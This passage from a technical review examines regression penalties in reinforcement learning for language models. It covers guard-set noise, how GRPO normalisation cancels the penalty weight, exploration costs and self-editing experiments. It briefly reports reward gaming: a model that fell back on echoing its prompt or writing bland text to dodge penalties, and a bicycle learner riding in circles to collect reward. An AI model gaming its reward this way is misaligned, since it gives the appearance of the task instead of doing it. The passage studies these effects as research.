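where the flip rate is the share of questions whose result changed in either direction. At a flip rate of 10%, a typical figure for the compressed models they studied, 100 questions give a standard deviation of 3.2 points instead of 6.5. The average false charge falls to 1.3 points, or 6.3 at λ = 5. Detecting a 2-point drop takes about 1,550 questions. Flip rates after training may be higher or lower than after compression. The medical fine-tuning run described earlier had a rate of about 7%.

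Even 1,550 questions are a lot for a reward that the trainer must compute repeatedly. Testing each of the 750 trial updates in one round of SEAL's training would take nearly 1.2 million answers. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, since these take computation but add no information. They found a way to shorten MMLU-Pro, a large knowledge test, by almost half while keeping most of the questions that flipped. If a penalty's test loses half its questions but keeps all the flips, the measured drop doubles, so the designer would have to halve λ to keep the penalty the same.

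It also helps to sample several answers to each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different tries, from *data noise*, which arises because the test contains these questions and not others. Averaging over tries reduces only prediction noise, but in comparisons between language models this is usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the typical standard errors for a difference between two models at about 50% accuracy were:

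| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one try | 6 | 11 |
| Same questions, one try | 4 | 8 |
| Same questions, averaged tries | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The saving can be even larger when the two models share an origin, as in a regression check. In an example with two training runs from the same starting model, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise.

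However, repeated tries cannot correct an unrepresentative guard set. If the 100 questions happen to cover only the part of a skill that the model kept, more tries will only measure that part more precisely.

### Tests and tolerances

Before penalising a measured drop in performance, a designer can test whether it is likely to be real. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after comparisons. It ignores questions whose result stayed the same and checks whether more of the others went from right to wrong than chance would explain. If the model has not become worse overall, each changed result is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

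Suppose 10 of 100 answers change, 8 from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the chance of at least 8 of the 10 going from right to wrong would be 5.5%. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the designer would not penalise this 6-point drop. If 13 answers turn wrong and 7 turn right, the drop is again 6 points, but the corresponding chance rises to 13%. The extra changes in both directions make the same drop weaker evidence of a real loss.

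A significance test makes a poor penalty on its own. A result that narrowly misses the threshold receives no penalty, while one more lost answer can trigger the full penalty. With a small guard set, the test misses most real losses. By Kübler and colleagues' approximation, it detects a real 2-point drop on 100 questions with a 10% flip rate only about one time in six. If the reference then moves to the new score, the undetected losses can add up, as in the example of ten small drops. False alarms also accumulate, and 750 tests at the 5% level can produce up to about 37 of them.

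A tolerance avoids the jump. With a tolerance of 5 points, the penalty is max(0, drop − 5). For two independent tests of 100 questions, the average false penalty falls from 2.6 points to 0.8. If the guard questions stay the same and the flip rate is 10%, it falls to less than 0.1. However, a real drop of exactly 5 points now receives the same average penalty as no real drop did before. A tolerance therefore works best with a fixed reference, which limits how much the model can lose in total without penalty, and with repeated tries, which allow the designer to keep the tolerance small.

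### Group normalisation removes λ

To apply the penalty to sampled answers, a trainer can mix old prompts into the training batches. On a prompt that the old model solved, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −λ. On a new prompt, a wrong answer earns 0. Raising λ would seem to strengthen the incentive to keep old skills.

Under GRPO, a heavier penalty has no such effect. For example, a model might sample eight answers to an old prompt and get six right. At λ = 0, the rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43 = 0.58 and the wrong ones get −0.75 / 0.43 = −1.73. At λ = 3, the rewards are six 1s and two −3s, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so the advantages are still 1 / 1.73 = 0.58 and −3 / 1.73 = −1.73.

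The same thing happens at every λ. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

(1 + λ)*c* − λ

Raising λ multiplies the rewards by 1 + λ and lowers them by λ. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scaling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, defines the advantage by exactly these two steps, in the formula given in the first section, and Hou notes that no such scaling and shift can alter it. A proof in *ViRA* (2026) covers the case in which every group has its own scaling and shift, so giving each old prompt a different λ doesn't change the advantage either. A numerical check in *SetGRPO* (2026) rescaled the rewards of fixed groups of answers in four ways and found no systematic change in the training signal.

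Other algorithms subtract a mean without dividing by the spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes one called Dr. GRPO, which also stops dividing by the length of the answer. RLOO, described in *Back to Basics* (2024), compares each answer with the mean of the other answers in its group. The advantages for the group with six right answers out of eight are:

| Algorithm | λ = 0: right / wrong | λ = 3: right / wrong |
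|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 / −0.75 | 1.00 / −3.00 |
| RLOO | 0.29 / −0.86 | 1.14 / −3.43 |

Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor, 8/7 for groups of eight, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives. In both, raising λ from 0 to 3 multiplies all advantages by four, including those of right answers. λ therefore increases the influence of the whole prompt, as if the prompt had appeared four times in the batch, and does not penalise errors more strongly than it rewards successes.

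### How much weight do old prompts get?

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives formulas for that influence. When rewards take only two values, GRPO and RLOO update the model in the same direction for any given prompt, towards its right answers and away from its wrong ones, but they weight the prompt differently. If ρ is the share of right answers, the weight is √(ρ(1 − ρ)) in GRPO and, apart from a constant factor, ρ(1 − ρ) in RLOO. Adding the penalty multiplies the RLOO weight by 1 + λ and leaves the GRPO weight unchanged.

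An old prompt on which the model has just begun to slip, with seven of eight answers right, has a weight of 0.33 in GRPO and 0.11 in Dr. GRPO when neither uses a penalty. A penalty with λ = 2 raises the Dr. GRPO weight to 0.33, almost the same as in GRPO without one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which already favours prompts that the model nearly always solves. But this equally favours new prompts that the model nearly always fails, so it does not protect old skills in particular.

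The extra weight matters only relative to the weight on other prompts. Adam, which most trainers use to turn gradients into parameter updates, divides the gradient by its usual size, and Hou points out that this cancels any factor common to the whole gradient. If every prompt in training carried the same λ, even Dr. GRPO would make about the same updates as without the extra weight.

Some implementations divide by the spread of the whole batch instead of each group's. According to the proof in *ViRA*, only a factor common to the whole batch then cancels, so a λ that applies only to old prompts still has an effect. It also affects the new task. For example, a batch might contain one old prompt with six of eight responses right and one new prompt with four of eight right. Each advantage is the reward minus its group's mean, divided by the batch's spread. At λ = 0, the advantages on the new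 prompt are +1.07 and −1.07. At λ = 3, the larger rewards on the old prompt widen the spread, and the new prompt's advantages shrink to +0.39 and −0.39.

With any of these algorithms, a group of answers that are all correct still gives no training signal. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that updates from other prompts can meanwhile weaken the skill. If the model solves a prompt on 98% of tries, every answer in a group of eight will be correct about 85% of the time, so the penalty starts to work only as the skill declines.

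The penalty also stops working once the skill is gone, because all eight answers are wrong, each receives −λ, and every advantage is zero again. No value of λ can recover a prompt that the model now always fails. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common in practice. In the last step of one of Hou's training runs, they made up 112 of the 256 sampled answers.

### When λ does change the update

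The cancellation requires all answers in a group to have the same two possible rewards. It fails when answers to the same prompt have different reference labels. This can happen when the model revises its answers after criticism and only some of its first answers were right.

Suppose that, of eight such exchanges, four end with a right answer and earn 1, two are wrong from start to finish and earn 0, and two go from right to wrong and earn −λ. The GRPO advantages are:

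| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the end | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Wrong throughout | −1.00 | 0.15 |
| Right, then wrong | −1.00 | −1.68 |

Now λ changes the training signal, but with an unwelcome side effect. At λ = 3, the two heavy penalties pull the group's mean reward down to −0.25. Answers that were wrong throughout have a reward of 0, so their advantage is positive and training makes them more probable, even though they are no better than before. In this group, this happens whenever λ exceeds 2. At very large λ, right answers and those that were wrong throughout have almost equal advantages, and training mainly discourages right-to-wrong changes.

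The other exception is a reward on weight updates. Each trial update has its own gain and drop, so λ can change which one scores highest, as it did for the two candidate updates in the first section. Normalising the rewards would not change their order. Wang and colleagues rank whole updates this way, so λ still affects the ranking in their method.

A regression penalty therefore affects training only if it differs between the items the algorithm compares. Suppose a developer tests the model on the guard set after each batch and subtracts λ times the drop from the reward of every answer in the next batch. Every answer in a group then loses the same amount, and the mean falls by that amount too, so the penalty cancels out in GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO.

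### Small penalties can become large

GRPO can magnify a small penalty that differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct and one of them gets a tiny penalty. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the penalised answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 0.001 or 10.

*ViRA* calculates this effect for a model that can zoom in on parts of an image and loses a little reward for an extra zoom. If only one answer in a group of 12 has this deduction and the rewards are otherwise equal, that answer gets an advantage of −3.32, whatever the size of the deduction. A wrong answer in a group that is half right gets only −1, so the algorithm discourages an unnecessary zoom more strongly than an error. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the same effect in language-model agents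 that received a small extra reward for predictions. When every attempt at a task failed, normalisation cancelled the coefficient meant to keep that reward small, and some advantages reached between 5 and 9 in either direction. Neither experiment penalised lost skills, but the same arithmetic applies to any small term in the reward.

Group normalisation can amplify noise in the guard set. If a group's answers are all equally good and their rewards differ only through random errors in the penalty, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those errors into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing this division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

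### Keeping λ in the algorithm

A designer can make λ affect old prompts by applying it after normalisation, multiplying the advantages of those prompts by 1 + λ. *DeepSeekMath* avoids a similar difficulty by adding its KL penalty directly to the training objective instead of to the reward, which keeps the penalty out of the advantage calculation. Sampling old prompts more often also raises their weight and gives the trainer more chances to detect an occasional failure.

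Another option is to remove the division by the spread, and experiments with small models suggest that new learning does about as well without it. In Hou's runs, Dr. GRPO finished at 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* reports that RLOO and GRPO both levelled off at about 74% when training a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle task. These runs had no old prompts to protect, so they don't test whether the restored λ would preserve old skills.

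## Do regression penalties reduce exploration and slow learning?

A model learns through changes that may turn out badly. When losses count for more than gains, fewer of those changes look worthwhile, and some routes to a better model are no longer rewarded. Arithmetic and the theory of cautious learning show how large these effects can be. Experiments on language models give less direct evidence, because they penalise wrong answers instead of lost skills.

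### How good must the odds be?

Suppose a change improves a model by one point with probability *p* and otherwise makes it worse by one point. With a penalty weight of λ, the expected reward is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

Leaving the model alone earns zero, so the change is worth making only if

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

If a reward adds 1 for each point of performance gained and subtracts λ for each point lost, a change that could gain or lose one point raises the expected reward only when its chance of success is above 50% at λ = 1, or above 80% at λ = 4. For a possible gain of *g* points and a possible loss of *f*, the threshold is λ*f* / (*g* + λ*f*), so at λ = 4 a change that could gain 4 points or lose 1 needs a chance of success above 50%.

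The penalty reduces net gains less than the threshold suggests, because it first rules out the changes least likely to succeed. For example, a trainer might have 1,000 possible changes that would each gain or lose one point, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the trainer judges each chance correctly, λ = 1 allows 500 changes, which on average bring 375 points of gains and 125 of losses. λ = 4 allows 200, which bring 180 points of gains and 20 of losses. The higher weight reduces losses by 84% and net gain by 36%, which may be a good trade when protecting a skill that is hard to restore.

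All this assumes that the trainer can choose to make no update. A method that must apply one of several updates at every step can't stop learning, however high λ is, but it will favour the safer ones. If one update is certain to gain 1 point and another is equally likely to gain 6 points or lose 2, the risky update has the higher expected reward only when λ is below 2.

A model can also have a safe option among its answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and a bland one 0, giving the bland answer is equivalent to doing nothing. Group normalisation cancels λ only when there are just two possible rewards. Here there are three, so λ still matters, even in GRPO.

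### Temporary dips

Another cost appears when a method adds up rewards over several updates. Suppose an old skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and then rises to 0.80. If gains count once and losses λ times, the path earns 0.20 − 0.10λ. That is +0.10 at λ = 1 and −0.10 at λ = 3, although the model ends in the same place. In general,

total reward = net change − (λ − 1) × sum of all drops

A skill that keeps returning to its old level still accumulates a net penalty. Ten dips of 2 points, each followed by a full recovery, reduce the total reward by 40 points at λ = 3. Measurement noise alone can produce 2-point swings.

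Temporary dips are a bigger problem for a method that scores each update separately. Such a method counts the fall from 0.70 to 0.60 but not the later recovery, so even at λ = 1 it rejects the update unless the new task gains enough to compensate. Lowering λ to 1 helps only if the method scores a long enough period to include the recovery.

There is a well-known way to add rewards without charging for detours. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give every state of the learner's world a number, called its potential, and reward each move by the difference in potential:

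added reward = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here Φ is the potential and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. With γ = 1 and the old-task score as the potential, the dip above gives a reward of −0.10 and the recovery gives +0.20. The total is the same as for a direct rise from 0.70 to 0.80, because the intermediate score cancels. The paper proves that such terms leave the best policy unchanged, and that no other kind of added term guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

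Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward design to reward terms that lack this form. In one case, a program learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. A penalty with λ above 1 distorts learning in the opposite direction, because every circle loses points and standing still becomes attractive.

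Potential-based terms can still speed up or slow down learning, although they don't change which policy is optimal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that they lead to the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Their effect on speed therefore depends on how good those estimates are.

A regression penalty is supposed to change which final model counts as best, so potential-based shaping, which guarantees that this stays the same, is unsuitable. The guarantee requires every possible ending of the training to have the same potential, so the last step cancels whatever penalties the earlier steps gave for lost skills. The reward shaping that Zweiger and colleagues suggested for SEAL therefore can't be strictly potential-based if it is to protect old skills. A designer can still let temporary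 losses cancel out during training by comparing the old skill only at the start and the end.

### The price of caution

So far we have assumed that the chances of success are known. A real learner has to discover them by trying things, and caution limits how much it can try. The simplest model of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The learner's *regret* is the reward it has missed by not always choosing the best option.

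*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds a safety rule that the learner's total earnings must never fall below a share 1 − α of what the default option would have earned. In the paper's example, a company wants to try new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time, so α is 0.1.

The algorithm first picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. If a pessimistic estimate shows that choosing this option could break the rule, it plays the default instead, which builds up slack. Suppose the default gives a reward of 0.5 per round. At α = 0.1, each default round adds 0.05 of slack, while an untested option might give no reward and use up 0.45. The learner therefore has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. At α = 0.01, it has to do so 99 times.

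With *K* alternatives, *n* rounds and a default payoff of μ₀, the regret is at most of the order

√(*nKL*) + *KL* / (αμ₀)

where *L* grows only logarithmically with *n*. The first term is the usual price of learning, and the second is the price of the safety rule. Halving α doubles the second term, but that term hardly grows with time, so in a long run it becomes a small part of the total. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The extra cost can be far lower if the default is already close to the best option and the alternatives are clearly bad, because the learner soon discards them.

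Caution may add more regret when payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round. The extra regret of the corresponding algorithm then grows with 1/α², so halving α quadruples it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm exists. The effect of a weight update depends on the updates before it, so a model in training may be closer to this case than to one with fixed payoffs.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to tasks with many connected steps. It concludes that a stricter rule, under which the learner must never do worse than the baseline, is impossible to satisfy.

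The comparison with model training is loose. A company can recover its old revenue at once by returning to its old website, but a model that loses a skill stays damaged until the trainer repairs it or restores a saved copy. The safety rule is also a limit, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh a regression penalty. Still, the analysis shows that caution hurts most at the start, because it delays learning when the learner knows least and would gain most from an experiment.

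### When early bad luck ends the search

In 2001, the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described another effect, the *hot stove effect*, in which a learner abandons an option after a bad start and so never gathers the evidence that would correct its opinion. The name refers to a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. Early good luck does less lasting harm, because the learner keeps trying the option and finds out how good it is.

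A penalty weight (λ) above 1 makes a learner more likely to abandon useful updates. Suppose one kind of update gains a point 70% of the time and loses a point otherwise. It is worth making at both λ = 1 and λ = 2, which require success rates above 50% and 67% respectively. If a learner adds up the rewards from these updates and permanently stops making them once the total falls below zero, the chance that it eventually stops is 43% at λ = 1 and 86% at λ = 2.

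Training that relies on a model's own answers has a milder version of this problem. When an answer scores badly, training makes the model sample it less often. If the score was wrong, there are then fewer chances to correct it. The same feedback can make a rare solution disappear as the model's answers become less varied.

### A model that retreated to safe text

The language-model experiments below all penalise wrong or otherwise undesirable answers rather than the loss of old skills, so they show how heavier punishment affects exploration in general.

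In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. The reward measured how closely a post resembled earlier posts that had drawn a lot of attention, and subtracted points for copying the prompt, repeating phrases, returning nothing and other faults. Useful posts typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8, while the penalties could add up to 0.85. The model fell back on echoing its prompt, then the standing instructions it received with every prompt, and then any familiar text.

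This is plausible because a creative post that earns 0.4 when it works and loses 0.85 when it fails every check beats a harmless post that scores zero, on average, only if it works more than 68% of the time. Copying was also penalised, by 0.2 to 0.3, so it was only relatively safe.

Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and advise keeping the combined penalty below half of the typical positive reward. They base this advice on an observation during development, without a controlled comparison. The paper also gives conflicting figures, with 0.85 appearing first as the total that caused the problem and, a few lines later, as the maximum after the fix, down from 2.8.

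In an earlier run, the model eventually wrote the same title and link in all eight answers to a prompt. Krishnan and Evans suggest that it had found a safe state, because identical rewards produce no update. That explains why the model stayed there, but not how it got there. Earlier updates must have made such answers more probable, perhaps because the reward penalised everything else.

### Can punishing errors preserve variety?

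In mathematics, heavier punishment has had nearly the opposite effect. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of ordinary training. One version of the model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shares of test problems solved on the MATH benchmark were:

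| Training | One try (%) | 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Penalising wrong answers alone achieved almost the full gain in single-try accuracy and did not reduce the share of problems solved within 256 tries. Rewarding right answers alone reduced that share by 5.7 points. Results on AIME 2025, a competition test, are weaker evidence for the same pattern. The model trained only on wrong answers solved 53.3% of the problems within 256 tries and the untrained model solved 46.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

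Zhu and colleagues explain the result by what each update does to the answers that the model did not sample. Take a model that gives right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answer C 50% of the time. Training adjusts the underlying scores from which the model computes these probabilities. In relative terms, one sampled answer changes them as follows:

| Sampled answer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
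|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewarded | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| B, rewarded | −0.40 | +0.90 | −0.50 |
| C, punished | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

Suppose a model can give two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. Rewarding A makes B less likely, while punishing C makes both A and B more likely, in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues add that the punishment stops once the model no longer makes the error, whereas rewards keep reinforcing answers to problems the model has already mastered.

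This explanation needs a qualification, because on average the two kinds of training do the same thing. If each row is weighted by how often the model gives that answer, rewarding A and B changes the three scores by +0.20, +0.05 and −0.25, and punishing C changes them by the same amounts. The difference in variety must therefore come from the details of real training, such as small samples and several updates per batch. For example, there is a 43% chance that eight sampled answers will not include B, and rewarding A then pushes B down. These chance drops can build up from batch to batch.

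Small samples can also favour rewards. When the model finds a rare right answer, a reward raises that answer's score sharply, as in the row for B. Punishing errors never produces such a jump, because it redistributes probability among the other answers according to how likely they already were. That suits a model that mostly needs to choose better among answers it can already produce. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models with strong prior abilities, and one of their best results came from such a model. Qwen3-4B, trained on wrong answers alone with its step-by-step "thinking" mode off, reached 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it could already reach with that mode on. The lack of jumps could hold a model back on material that is new to it.

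### Old answers change the result

Punishing errors is much riskier when the answers come from an outdated copy of the model. Trainers often accept a somewhat outdated copy because generating and checking fresh answers takes time. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH problems and updated the copy that wrote the answers only every 250 steps.

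In one set of experiments, right answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, minus a baseline equal to the group's mean reward plus an adjustable offset. Suppose half of the answers are right, so the mean is zero. With no offset, right and wrong answers have advantages of +1 and −1. With an offset of −0.1, the advantages are +1.1 and −0.9, which puts slightly more weight on successes. All seven runs without an offset collapsed, while seven runs at −0.1 trained more stably. Positive offsets, which put more weight on failures, made training collapse sooner. Very low baselines slowed learning.

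When a model trains on fresh answers, a penalty stops affecting an answer once the model stops giving it, because that answer no longer appears in the training batch. An old batch still contains the answer, so training on that batch keeps lowering the answer's probability long after the model has dropped it. In a simplified setting without a neural network, Arnal and colleagues prove that the range of surviving answers shrinks abruptly, usually to a single one, when the baseline reaches the average reward. They conclude that training on old answers should give more weight to successes than to failures.

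### Which errors, and which part of an error?

A penalty can also discriminate between errors. Xu and colleagues, whose account of narrowing appeared earlier, compare the probability of each wrong answer with its probability under the starting model. Their method, ACE, multiplies the usual GRPO penalty by

1 + α log(1 + e^*c*)

where *c* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and α, which they set to 1, controls the strength. (It has nothing to do with the α of the safety rule.) If training has left a wrong answer as likely as before, *c* is 0 and the multiplier is 1.69. At *c* = 2 it is 3.13, and at *c* = −3 it is only 1.05. Because ACE applies the multiplier after normalisation, GRPO can't cancel it.

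Xu and colleagues tested ACE on 500 MATH problems, allowing 32 tries at each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 93.5% before reinforcement learning, 91.3% after plain GRPO and 94.3% with ACE. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.8% before reinforcement learning, 79.3% after plain GRPO and 81.5% with ACE. ACE therefore reduced the narrowing seen under plain GRPO in both models, but reversed it only in Qwen.

Some of the benefit may come from punishing all errors more, since the multiplier is well above 1 even when *c* is 0. The method also divides *c* by the length of the answer, which probably brings most values close to zero. A variant that adds nothing unless *c* is positive scored 93.1% on the Qwen model. It kept 1.8 points of the 3.0-point gain, which suggests that targeting reinforced errors helps.

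ACE is closer to a regression penalty than the other methods here because it measures each error against an earlier version of the model. But it does this only on the training problems, so *c* might not change if the model lost an old skill outside them.

*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) varies the penalty within an answer by giving more weight to the words that most influence the final result. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 62.0% when these weights applied only to wrong answers, 58.8% when they applied to all answers and 58.2% when they applied only to right ones. Plain GRPO reached 57.7%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the first two settings were less than a point apart, and the paper lists only one random seed. The comparison suggests that locating the faulty step in a wrong answer helps, but it does not test a larger penalty on errors, since the typical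 weight stays at about 1.

### What separates the good results from the bad?

In the mathematics experiments, a model can avoid the penalty only by finding the right answer. If it copies the question or writes something bland, it gets the problem wrong and receives the full penalty. In the social media experiment, a model could avoid most of the penalties by writing dull text. This difference probably matters more than the size of the penalty, although the experiments also differ in their models, rewards and training methods.

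A regression penalty on weight updates resembles the social media case because a model can nearly always protect its old skills by learning little. When λ is high, this may earn the highest reward. The good results from punishing mathematical errors are therefore only weak evidence that a regression penalty wouldn't slow learning. They also don't show that it would keep a model's behaviour varied, and the self-editing model of Wang and colleagues did lose diversity during training.

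### Softening the penalty

A trainer could start with a low λ and raise it during training. Raising λ from 1 to 4 would increase the threshold from 50% to 80%, so the model could take risks early and consolidate later. There seems to be no published test of such a schedule for regression penalties. The schedule would need a reference score fixed at the start and skills that later training can recover.

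Conservative bandits take the opposite order, starting with strict caution and exploring more freely as slack builds up. This suits the company in the example, which has to earn money every day and can be ruined by an early loss. A laboratory that releases only the finished model can accept a bad week in the middle of training, so the other order suits it better. Starting with caution makes more sense for a system that keeps learning while people use it.

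A tolerance, which leaves small drops unpenalised, directly lowers the chance of success an update needs. Suppose an update could gain 4 points or lose 6, and λ is 4. Without a tolerance, it needs an 86% chance of success. If the first 5 points of any drop are unpenalised, it needs only 50%. With a fixed reference, a tolerance of 10 points would also let the old skill fall from 0.70 to 0.60 without a penalty. In the bandit analysis, α plays a similar role, and a larger α reduces the extra regret. However, the model may permanently lose as much performance as the tolerance allows.

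Delayed checks allow temporary dips without accepting a permanent loss. If the trainer tests the old skill only after both updates, the path from 0.70 through 0.60 to 0.80 counts as a gain. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) proves that the safety rule adds less regret as checks become less frequent, until the regret bound matches that of a learner without the rule. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, an algorithm that had to satisfy the rule only in the last round also did very well, because it could explore early.

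Waiting to judge also reduces the hot stove effect. In the example with a 70% success rate, a learner that judges the updates once, after ten attempts, wrongly rejects them 5% of the time at λ = 1 and 35% of the time at λ = 2. The learner that could quit at any moment did so in 43% of cases at λ = 1 and 86% at λ = 2.

The drawback of late checks is that they don't show which update did the damage. If an old skill has declined over ten updates between tests, the trainer can restore the copy saved before those updates, but this also discards what the model learned from the harmless ones.

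## Does a forgetting penalty preserve knowledge when a model edits its own weights?

The closest thing to a direct test of a regression penalty is an experiment in which a language model writes a stream of passages into its own weights. One version was trained with the penalty in its reward and another without it. The penalised version retained more of the earlier passages than the unpenalised one, but it ended up answering fewer questions about them correctly than a model that had never read them.

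### Self-edits without a penalty

Zweiger and colleagues tested forgetting in SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training text. A single self-edit raised accuracy on questions about a passage to 47.0%, compared with 32.7% for the untrained model. They then gave the model eight passages in a row, applied a self-edit for each, and retested it on all the passages so far after each update. SEAL's reward did not depend on older passages.

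Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as edits accumulated, but the model did not collapse. Each score had a standard error of about 2 to 4 points, so the experiment is better evidence of a downward trend than of the exact loss on any one passage.

The same kind of procedure did collapse over a longer stream, when Wang and colleagues ran it on 100 passages. Right after learning a passage, the model correctly answered 13.70% of the questions about it, and at the end of the stream it correctly answered 1.30% of the questions about earlier passages. The unedited model scored 28.17%, so the edits had damaged more than the model's memory of the passages.

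### How the model chooses where to write

*Self-Consolidating Language Models*, or SCoL, appeared in May 2026. It takes its training text ready-made from a frozen SEAL model and lets the new model decide only which of its own layers to change. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The passages and their questions come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia. For each training passage, the procedure is as follows:

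1. The model reads the passage with its implications and writes a list of up to ten layers. It does this ten times, with some randomness.
2. For each list, the training program attaches LoRA adapters to those layers in a copy of the current model and trains them on the implications. The trial copies differ only in which layers have changed.
3. Each trial copy answers about five questions on the new passage, plus the questions on all earlier passages. A separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct marks the answers.
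4. The program merges the adapter with the highest reward into the model and discards the other nine. The changed model then receives the next passage.
5. The program also compares the ten lists in pairs and records which of the two earned more, dropping any pair whose rewards differ by less than 5 points.

After 50 passages, the program restores the model to its state before the first passage and trains it on the recorded preferences. The training method, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), raises the probability of the better list in each pair relative to the worse one until the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a set factor, about 2.7 in the main experiment. SEAL instead trains the model to imitate its best self-edits. When Wang and colleagues tried that kind of training here, the model was soon repeating the same few lists.

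The main experiment used two such rounds, followed by a test on 100 new passages. In the test, the model wrote one list per passage, and the program applied it without trying alternatives or computing a reward. The test therefore measured whether the model had learned from the penalty to choose layers whose edits preserve knowledge of old passages.

### What the two rewards compare

When passages come with questions, SCoL uses the accuracy reward from the first section, which measures how far accuracy on each earlier passage has dropped since the model first learned it. Those starting scores don't affect how candidates for the same passage rank, so with λ = 1 the top candidate is the one with the highest sum of accuracy on the new passage and average accuracy on earlier ones.

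This gives each old answer little weight. With five questions per passage, one new answer is worth 20 points. At the fiftieth passage, the 49 earlier passages have about 245 questions, so one old answer is worth about 0.4 points. A candidate that gets one more new question right wins even if it loses 48 more old answers than its rival. The 5-point cut-off weakens the penalty further. If two candidates do equally well on the fiftieth passage, the program records a preference only if they differ by at least 13 old answers.

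IPO also treats all pairs that pass the cut-off the same, so a list that won by 6 points counts as much as one that won by 60. A larger λ can therefore change which list wins and which pairs pass the cut-off, but it cannot make a particular preference count for more.

When passages have no questions, SCoL rewards a rise in the log-likelihood of the new text and penalises the average percentage fall in the log-likelihoods of old texts since the previous step. The program multiplies that percentage by the average magnitude of the old texts' log-likelihoods at the previous step. For example, if one old text's log-likelihood falls 10% from −100 and another's falls 5% from −1,000, the program multiplies the average fall of 7.5% by 550, which gives a penalty of about 41. A plain average of the two falls, 10 and 50, would give 30.

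Neither version of the penalty is truncated, so an update that repairs earlier damage earns credit.

### Results on 100 passages

Retention here is the average accuracy on the earlier passages at the end of the stream.

| Method | Acquisition (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 28.17 | 28.17 |
| Training on all 100 passages at once | 26.52 | 26.52 |
| SEAL, one passage at a time | 13.70 | 1.30 |
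| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.78 | 20.10 |
| SCoL without the penalty (λ = 0) | 34.30 | 14.64 |
| SCoL with the penalty (λ = 1) | 35.40 | 20.46 |

The penalty raised retention by 5.8 points. The standard errors are 1.6 points without the penalty and 1.3 with it, so the difference is about 2.8 times its own standard error. With three runs per condition, that is almost exactly the usual 5% threshold for significance. Acquisition rose by 1.1 points, which is well within the noise given standard errors of 2.0 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is fairer to say that the penalty did not visibly reduce new learning at this setting.

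These standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because the three runs vary the random seed of the LoRA updates but not the training of the selector (the part of the model's behaviour that picks layers). Two selectors trained with the same λ would see different candidate lists and could learn to pick layers differently. Measuring this variation would require training several selectors for each value of λ.

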